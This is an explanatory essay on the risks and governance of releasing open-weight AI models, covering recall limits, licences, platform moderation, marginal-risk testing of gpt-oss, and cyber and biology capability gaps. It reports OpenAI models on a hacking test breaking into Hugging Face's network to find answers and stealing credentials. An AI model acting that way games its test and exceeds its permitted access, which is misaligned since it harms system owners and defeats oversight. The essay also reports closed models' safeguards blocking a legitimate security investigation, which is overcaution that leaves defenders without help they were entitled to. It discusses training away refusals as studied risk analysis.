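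His reasoning helps to sort open-weight releases. Existing laws and ordinary caution may be enough for the small models that make up most downloads, but a model that could help someone start an epidemic belongs with the rare disasters. A small developer needs to be as careful as a large one, because nobody can recall published weights. Armstrong suggests that small companies need to worry less than large ones because regulators can more easily withdraw their products, but that does not apply to published weights.

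Conformity can also strengthen groups that are already powerful. The working paper imagines mafia bosses who can each break up their cartel by leaving it. Society is better off if they act on their own judgement. Critics of the large AI companies could say the same about an agreement among those companies to withhold weights. Such an agreement might protect the public, the companies' profits, or both.

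### When any one of many can refuse

If every actor has a veto, the curse works in reverse and the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. By the same mathematics, when five reviewers must all approve a release worth V* = +1, it goes ahead only 42% of the time, although each would approve it 84% of the time. Adding reviewers makes a harmful release less likely but also blocks more good ones.

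A developer can later release a model it withheld but can't undo a release, which is some reason to accept wrongly blocking a few good models. A majority rule makes this mistake far less often. In the mathematical model, requiring three votes out of five lets through 97% of good releases and only 3% of harmful ones.

A veto or a vote restrains only the developers who agree to obey it. If four companies submit their models to a strict panel and a fifth does not, the panel may stop the four from releasing useful models while the fifth releases a harmful one.

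## What can still be controlled after release

If the company that published its model comes to agree with the four that held back, it can delete its own page and ask hosting platforms to remove other people's copies. But it can't delete copies on private computers, and it usually doesn't know who has them.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

DeepNude, an application that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, shows how little a withdrawal can achieve. Its creator took it down in 2019 after a public outcry, but other people reconstructed the model and posted their versions on GitHub. GitHub removed them, yet Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale still found several copies there in the autumn of 2023, as they report in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, their study of how GitHub, Hugging Face and the image-model site Civitai handle such cases.

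People also make more copies when they expect models to be removed. After Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models they had saved as favourites. Civitai later introduced a private storage service, Vault, and advertised that customers would keep access to a model even if the site deleted it. According to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late*, a blogger who feared for Hugging Face's future advised people in November 2026 to save the open models they cared about, including ones too large for their current computers.

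A developer also cannot replace a faulty version of a model that people have already downloaded. Open-source software has a milder form of this problem. Drupal's founder explains in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* that when someone reports a security flaw in the website-building system, its security team prepares a fix and tells site owners to upgrade. Most site owners have a reason to upgrade because the fix protects them, but someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

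Derivative models make a recall harder. A quantised or fine-tuned model is a different file from the original, often with a new name and uploader, so anyone looking for copies has to recognise these versions too. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into them, as CBS News notes. Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during training, but they have to do that before release.

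Taking a model off a popular site makes it harder to find, which may stop someone acting on impulse. A determined person can still use the model if they find a surviving copy.

### Gates on downloads

Hugging Face lets developers require people to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading a model. The developers of StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, used this option. Terms that a person has actively accepted are generally easier to enforce than terms merely posted on a page. For Llama 2, Meta also supplied a list of approved email addresses, and only people on the list could download the model from Hugging Face.

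Hugging Face did not verify the contact details people gave to access gated models. Gorwa and Veale suggest that such a gate may be closer to "friction theatre" than to a real barrier. Small developers rarely have the staff or the motivation to check applicants. Even a careful check covers only the first download, and the LLaMA leak showed how fast a restricted model can spread after that.

In 2018, GitHub apparently limited downloads of a popular face-swapping program to logged-in users. The restriction seems to have disappeared the following year. Platforms can also switch off a model's built-in demonstration, disable one-click deployment or leave the model out of search results. These steps deter casual visitors but do little to stop anyone who knows how to run a downloaded file.

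### Licences that forbid uses

Anyone who breaks the terms of a behavioural-use licence, like the one BigScience gave BLOOM, loses permission to use the model. The terms vary widely, as some of Gorwa and Veale's examples show.

| Model or licence | Some of what the licence rules out |
|---|---|
| OpenRAIL, a family of licences that Hugging Face promotes | Inferring certain sensitive facts about a person, predicting health to price insurance, predicting criminality, making realistic depictions of people or events without declaring them synthetic |
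| Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi | Exploiting or harming children or other living beings |
| Baichuan 2, from China | Breaking Chinese law |
| Llama 2, from Meta | Using the model to improve other models, or bringing a copyright claim against Meta over it |
| A framework for making synthetic singing voices | Illegal, religious or political activities |

OpenRAIL licences covered 0.5% of the models on Hugging Face in late September 2022 and 9.8% four months later. These figures measure how many developers chose such a licence, not how much misuse the licences prevented.

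Someone has to notice a breach of the license and act on it. The copyright holder can do this, but it can't see what people do on their own machines, and it has no obligation to enforce its terms. A person harmed by a model will usually have to persuade the copyright holder or a platform to act for them.

Hugging Face can also enforce licences, because its content policy covers material that violates them. It sees only what people upload, so it can remove a published derivative that breaks the terms but can't stop a fraudster from running the original model on their own computer. Its staff have to interpret the terms too. Under OpenRAIL, for instance, they might have to decide whether a model's fake nudes are "realistic".

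Gorwa and Veale's most detailed enforcement case involves the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. In August 2023 Hugging Face received a request to remove a model that apparently let people produce recordings of Xi singing. Staff took it down because the licence of the underlying voice software forbade political use. They also removed a similar model named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use for him, but published no request for its removal.

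Hugging Face at first hid details of the request. After journalists reported the case, the company said that the copyright holder had made the request. It remains unclear whether Chinese officials had applied any pressure. GitHub had received similar requests from China in 2021, based on Chinese law, and apparently refused to remove the programs worldwide.

The licence got the model taken down, but this protected a head of state from satire, which is not what most supporters of these licences have in mind. Vague licence terms give platforms grounds to remove harmful models, but they also give powerful people grounds to demand the removal of harmless ones.

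### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face's first terms of service, dated May 2021, allowed the company to remove anything that caused it concern but gave little idea of which models would do so. A year later, the company had to decide whether one particular model did.

In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, announced that he had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and extremism. He had let the resulting chatbot, GPT-4chan, post on the board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on the site.

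A graduate student who tested GPT-4chan with harmless tweets reported that it answered one with a racial slur and another with a conspiracy theory about Jews. Prominent researchers argued that the model was likely to cause harm and that its creator, Yannic Kilcher, had acted unethically by letting it interact with 4chan's users.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's discussion page that he did not support the experiment. He was willing to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demonstration and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked all access. In June 2022 employees explained that they had found no licence or gate that would limit the model to research. One user objected that a model is only a tool, and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect hate speech.

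The block kept casual visitors from getting GPT-4chan, but it did not affect anyone who had already downloaded the model. GPT-J and the collection of posts were also both public, so someone else could have used them to make a similar model.

Hugging Face then set standards for comments in an August 2022 policy, but for models it only invited public discussion. In June 2023 it extended its list of restricted content to models. The list included hate speech, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and anything promoting weapons development.

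Hugging Face left GPT-4chan's page online after blocking the download, so anyone could follow the argument over the model, and Kilcher had a chance to defend his project. In the Xi case, it deleted the discussion pages along with the models, so outsiders could not read what people had said.

### Models of real people

Hosting platforms also have to deal with thousands of image models fine-tuned to depict one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded them 14.9 million times between the site's opening in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

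The researchers also checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer open-weight image generator. They judged that about 2,000 of the models depicted a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the models depicting a real person came with any sign that the person had agreed.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in late 2024 | No content published without the explicit consent of the people represented | No sexual or suggestive images of real people, but no explicit ban on models that could make them |
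| Stable Diffusion models depicting a real person | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux models depicting a real person | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Downloads of these models | About 78,000 a month | About 1.5 million in total |

Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer what the models were for. Only about 250 of the 2,000 models met their test for sexual content, usually because the name referred to an adult film performer. The true number is probably higher, since uploaders had a reason to hide a purpose that both sites prohibited. Among the models tagged "Celebrity", 14.5% were also tagged "sexy". Download counts can't show how many images people made or how many women they harmed.

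Civitai's rules applied to images on its site, including those that users generated there. An uploader could comply by advertising a model with modest pictures. Users could still download the model and make sexual images at home, so the rules gave the women depicted limited protection.

Hugging Face had a stricter rule than Civitai and far fewer of these models, but the rule may not explain the difference. Civitai specialises in images and attracts different users, and the researchers used different cut-offs on each site to exclude rarely downloaded models. Hugging Face was also still hosting nearly 200 models that probably broke its rule, which suggests it mostly waited for complaints.

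Civitai seems to have enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children more actively. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them, although their search of names and descriptions would miss a well-disguised model. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month. These results suggest that a platform can enforce a clear rule if it looks for violations itself.

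The researchers recommend that platforms require proof of consent before hosting a model of a real person, and that they ban people who repeatedly break the rules. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, but that is less than 3% of the total, and about 1,400 other people had uploaded one each. Banning the busiest accounts would therefore leave most of the models in place, whereas requiring proof of consent would affect all of them. People could still make such models on a home computer, but would find it harder to distribute them to strangers.

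### The platforms' own decisions

In each of these cases, a company that had not built the model decided whether the public could easily get it. Gorwa and Veale found that the platforms had little legal guidance and mostly made up their own rules. Civitai, which had fewer than ten employees, admitted that it had copied its first terms of service from a standard text and that none of its staff were lawyers. When the artist SamDoesArts complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai responded with a contest for the best imitation.

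Platforms also face a version of the unilateralist's curse. If Hugging Face refuses to host a model but another site accepts it, people can download it from the other site. The refusal still matters because so many people look for models on Hugging Face.

A platform's owner may also influence its decisions, or people may suspect that it does. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft had bought three years earlier, removed code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software. The removal angered security researchers, partly because they normally publish such demonstrations once a fix is available and partly because Microsoft owned GitHub. GitHub drafted a broad new policy on harmful code, then narrowed it in response to comments from its existing users.

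### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion in equity to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. By then the platform hosted over three million models.

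*It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and regarded concentrated power as the biggest risk in AI. This time, Hugging Face approached Nvidia first. Delangue said the company needed more resources, scale and visibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would support models from every developer, work with a range of chips and cloud companies, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. Commentators quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) replied that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips.

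These promises mainly address the concerns of Nvidia's competitors and leave open who would decide whether a model like GPT-4chan stays online. Nvidia has a commercial reason to be permissive, because people who download models need chips to run them. It may also face pressure to be stricter. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* quotes Nvidia warning investors that government restrictions could hurt the Hugging Face platform.

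Some users already look for signs of Nvidia's influence. Hugging Face removed a modified version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy. According to Qazinform, the publication Hive Security stressed that nothing linked the removal to Nvidia.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action.

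Huang resigned in November 2026, and Colette Kress became interim chief executive. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, but Hugging Face gave no new details about the deal. Developers and users who depend on the platform do not yet know who will own it or whether a new Nvidia chief will feel bound by Huang's promises.

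### Whom a closed company can cut off

Closed companies often cite their power to cut off users as a reason to keep weights private. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a dangerous path, because nobody can monitor abuse of a published model or revoke access to it. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) replies that companies can revoke access only for their customers, because the power comes from a contract, and that the people Amodei was worried about were never customers.

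Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which has publicly opposed heavy restrictions on open weights. He accepts that nobody can "unrelease" a model. But he points out that most laboratories publishing the strongest open-weight models are outside the United States, so a rule binding only American companies would leave those models available.

He thinks the software around a model now matters more than the model itself. One developer can build a nurses' advice line and another a telephone scam on the same weights. dri.es similarly argues that whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can use and which actions need a person's approval. These controls can prevent accidents in an honest company's product, but they don't constrain a scammer, who sets his own permissions.

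Krikorian is right that Anthropic can't cut off someone who is running Kimi K3 on private hardware. But he goes too far in suggesting that dangerous people are never customers, since Anthropic has banned Claude users over possible biological weapons work. It also reported their accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

A banned customer can still switch to an open-weight model, so the ban achieves less if that model is good enough to do the same work.

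## How much risk a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what already exists without it. Another open-weight model adds little if anyone who wants to cause harm already has something just as good. A model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus may only be repeating what is on Wikipedia, so an alarming answer doesn't show that the release made anyone less safe.

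### Working through one threat

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. They ask six questions about each threat. The table summarises their answers for AI that finds vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers break in.

| Question | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| What is the threat, and who would carry it out? | Lone hackers, small groups or governments could use AI to find flaws automatically |
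| How much risk exists without open-weight models? | A good deal: an attacker needs only one flaw, a defender has to deal with all of them, and tools that search for flaws are decades old |
| What defences exist? | Layers of protection, defenders' own searches for flaws, and rewards for people who report them |
| What do open-weight models add? | No known case of criminals using one successfully for this; owners of closed models may also struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's |
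| How easily can defences adapt? | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not upset the balance between attack and defence |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the marginal risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but reached the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images. Open-weight image generators let people with no skill depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop, and had already harmed people. The method can produce findings against open release, which counts in its favour because several of the co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including EleutherAI, Meta and Hugging Face.

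How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what the analyst compares it with. A developer can compare it with the world as it is, or with offering the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the API isn't automatically safe, because people get around its safeguards too.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly completed some of the steps. Those studies could still be right, but they did not show on their own that open models had made anything worse. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that most research still did not evaluate marginal risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) called it unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones. A shortage of studies is a poor reason for a developer to assume the risk is low,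 particularly when it can't take the model back.

Kapoor and colleagues don't offer their method as a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh the risks against the benefits, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers often test how reliably a finished model refuses harmful requests, but this test is of limited use for an open-weight model because users can train the refusals away. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained private copies of the larger version to stop refusing and to do as well as possible at biology or hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. It considers an attacker with technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could improve such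 a model but couldn't build one from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It compared its altered copies of the model with its own closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models.

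| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Level with the best on two, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on one, clearly ahead of all on one |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | Roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
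| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero unless they had hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Extra training on hacking barely helped, since the model mostly failed because of poor time management and clumsy use of tools. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the High threshold, and Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small.

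The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave hostile training to its own model but tested the Chinese models as published. However, even without that training, gpt-oss was clearly ahead on a test of finding errors in real laboratory procedures, which experts had written from their own work so that the answers would not be online. "Small" was therefore a judgement about the tests taken together.

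The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret. It shows that gpt-oss was less capable than a model OpenAI considered tolerable, but the biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most that an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If tricking o3 is difficult, attackers did not already have those abilities, and publishing a slightly weaker model without effective safeguards could still add risk.

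*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel published the following month, objected that OpenAI had measured risk against a changing baseline, used its own framework and decided without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with the testing, which answers part of this objection, but OpenAI did not need its approval for the release. Critics could challenge the testing partly because OpenAI had published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

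### Removing knowledge before training

A developer that can't stop people from retraining a model can try to limit the dangerous knowledge it contains. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

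O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a more encouraging result by filtering much more thoroughly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after training could withstand. Filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

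The two results are compatible because a model can still learn a fact when half the documents containing it are removed, but not when all of them are. O'Brien and colleagues' models were also far smaller than gpt-oss, and a larger model might infer some of the missing material from the biology left in its training data.

A more immediate weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied alongside a request, for example by a search tool. Web browsing was one of the main things that improved OpenAI's altered biology model, so an attacker with an internet connection could recover some of what the developer had removed. Filtering is also less promising against hacking, which draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful to everyone else.

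### Beginners in a laboratory

A model that does well on written questions may still be little help to a beginner doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 novices, randomly assigned to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

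Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a novice's chances or that it considerably reduced them. The results are still evidence against the claim that models of that generation could turn a typical beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

The trial compared language models with the internet and did not test the effect of open weights, so it bears on release only indirectly. If these models gave beginners little practical help, publishing the weights of a similar model would have added little to what beginners could do. The result does not show how much the models would help trained biologists, who might get more out of the same answers. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and both open and closed models have improved a great deal since.

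### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects marginal risk because it determines how long an ability is available only behind a company's safeguards. Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the earlier closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has several estimates of this gap. The British government's AI Security Institute published its own in July 2026, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

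| What the researchers measured | When | How far the best open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber ability (UK AISI) | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber ability (UK AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

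Epoch AI put the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models at 8 points on its index in May, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two organisations' cyber figures together suggest that open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill roughly half a year after closed ones. The organisations used different tests, so the apparent narrowing and later widening of the cyber gap doesn't establish a trend.

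UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short problems, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on these problems. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

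The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. Safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. A long attack on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with equivalent closed models.

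Later open-weight models are stronger. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but still well behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping write working attacks.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader cyber index later placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. A developer could therefore make the same release appear to add a new danger or none by choosing which benchmark to use.

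UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get an equivalent without safeguards. It declined to predict whether open models would soon match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If open models catch up in the usual four to seven months, defenders have little time left.

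### When small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues saw a problem with their own method. A series of open-weight releases can reach a dangerous level of capability even if each is only slightly more capable than the one before it.

Suppose nobody should publish a model that scores 70 or more out of 100 on some test of dangerous abilities, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Ten developers then publish in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, which is about the smallest lead that gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests. A rule that forbids only large increases would stop a developer from going from 40 to 70 at once, but it would allow all ten of these releases, even though the tenth model scores 70.

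*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares a series of small increases in risk to the frog that doesn't notice water slowly coming to the boil. It also mentions a European transport rule that a new system must be no riskier overall than the best existing one, which keeps overall risk from rising. Risk can keep rising when AI developers accept a "small" increase measured from a competitor's latest model. Developers also use different baselines, so two companies can agree on what a model can do but disagree about its marginal risk.

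The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. Once the least worried developer releases a model with a given ability, every other developer can point out that the ability is already available. A company that does no testing can therefore make a careful company's next release look harmless.

Ignoring the baseline would be a mistake too. Once a model is freely available, blocking another just like it deprives people of the second model's benefits and protects almost nobody. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk, which in practice means setting a capability limit in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. But a fixed limit works only until one developer exceeds it. After that, developers who still comply put themselves at some disadvantage, with little benefit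 to the public.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the limit should be stricter for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards can reduce some of the danger. They also think that misuse of the largest open models will mostly come from well-funded groups, since these models are expensive to run and adapt. This makes lone criminals less of a concern, but only until smaller models become as capable. Z.ai, one of the leading publishers of open weights, co-wrote the framework and so accepts that open models need a wider margin of safety.

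### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights argue that a long series of releases could leave everyone safer if each one helps the people protecting computers or public health more than it helps attackers.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's internal network to look for the answers (Fortune, 2026). They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also uses AI, detected the intrusion.

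Staff then had to make sense of a record of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first sent it to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. The models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. None of the stolen credentials in the record left the company.

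Safeguards on closed models can block legitimate work, a drawback their supporters can overlook. An investigator's request may look just like a criminal's, and refusing both puts the investigator at a disadvantage if the criminal has another tool. A team with its own copy of a model can use it in an emergency without anyone's approval.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Companies with closed models could approve security teams before an attack, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for their strongest hacking tools. This helps only organisations that register before they are attacked. GLM-5.2 helped to explain the break-in after it happened, which doesn't show that it could prevent one. Hugging Face also had the hardware and experts to run a large model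 at short notice, unlike most organisations that get hacked.

Delangue concluded more broadly that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, thought this was overstated. In The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

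### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Both sides can cite evidence from the web browser Firefox. In February 2026, Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, and Anthropic says fixes reached hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla then used the more capable Mythos Preview to find more. Defenders benefited from these models without anyone publishing the weights.

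However, attackers can learn from the fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox's code is public, and a fix can appear there before users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, that would have required only one click from the victim.

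Researchers made these attacks, so they are not evidence that criminals have done the same. But they undermine the assumption behind Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate in 2024, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A closed model could presumably do this work too, but its owner could notice and block the customer.

How much a delay helps depends on how fast people install fixes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models AI releases as a game between attackers and defenders, uses an average of 63 days for the software industry to repair a flaw, or about one in nine of the remaining flaws each week. At that rate, 79% would still be open after two weeks, which is how long Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models. About 13% of the flaws would remain after four months and 3% after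 seven.

In the game, releasing a model to everyone at once makes attackers and defenders both move faster, and neither gains. Society is better off when defenders get a head start, and the size of that head start matters more than how capable the models are. The game's estimates of each model's capabilities came from a panel of language models, so they deserve little confidence. The reasoning about timing is more reliable, but it covers only flaws that defenders have found, and a head start doesn't help an organisation that doesn't use it.

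### Why biology may favour attackers

A vaccine cannot be distributed overnight the way a software patch can. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei disputed the claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, which he attributed to an industry letter in favour of open weights. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as an illustration.

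Amodei's company sells closed models, but his argument can be judged without trusting him. Giving everyone the same model can help defenders only if they can act on what they learn, and a vaccine has to be made, tested and distributed after it is designed. However, his argument applies only if a model can give that much help. The trial with 153 novices found no such effect from mid-2025 models, and Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures. Amodei says testing before release should settle the question, and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

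Some forecasters expect the best closed models to make up for the defenders' disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested that by the time a terrorist group could build a biological weapon with an open model, governments would have far more powerful systems that could detect the plot or limit the damage. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post by a supporter of open-source software, replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models. No country could set that up alone, and many people who fear biological weapons would fear the surveillance too. The post also argues that closed models are not far enough ahead of open ones for this defence to be reliable.

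## Release norms proposed by developers and researchers

Tests can show what a model can do, but someone still has to decide which results justify releasing it and what to do when testers disagree. Developers and researchers have been proposing rules for these decisions since 2019. The table compares six of them.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | What happens by default | Who can object |
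|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release (2019) | The developer | How people use and misuse smaller versions | The next version follows after a pause | Research partners and the public, between stages |
| Review board (2022) | The developer, after hearing the board | A researcher's written proposal | No access without approval | Board members |
| Withholding at first (2023) | The developer, or a government if the stakes are high | A risk assessment that includes attempts to misuse the model | Models that prove too dangerous go out by safer routes | Outside testers and regulators |
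| Tiers (2025) | The developer, within standards that others set | Tests against particular threats | More access only after evidence of safety | Expert evaluators |
| Permission by default (2025) | The developer | Outside tests, if necessary | The weights go out | A regulator with firm evidence of unacceptable risk |
| Waiting for an incident (2026) | The developer, until a government steps in | A real attack | The weights go out | Anyone may warn, but campaigners don't seek a ban |

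### GPT-2 in four stages

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest version. It held back three larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to learn from each version before publishing the next, and hoped to give the public time to become warier of what they read. OpenAI released the last version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November 2019 (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

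| Stage in 2019 | Weights | What OpenAI reported or released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a short account of possible misuse |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the New York Times |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

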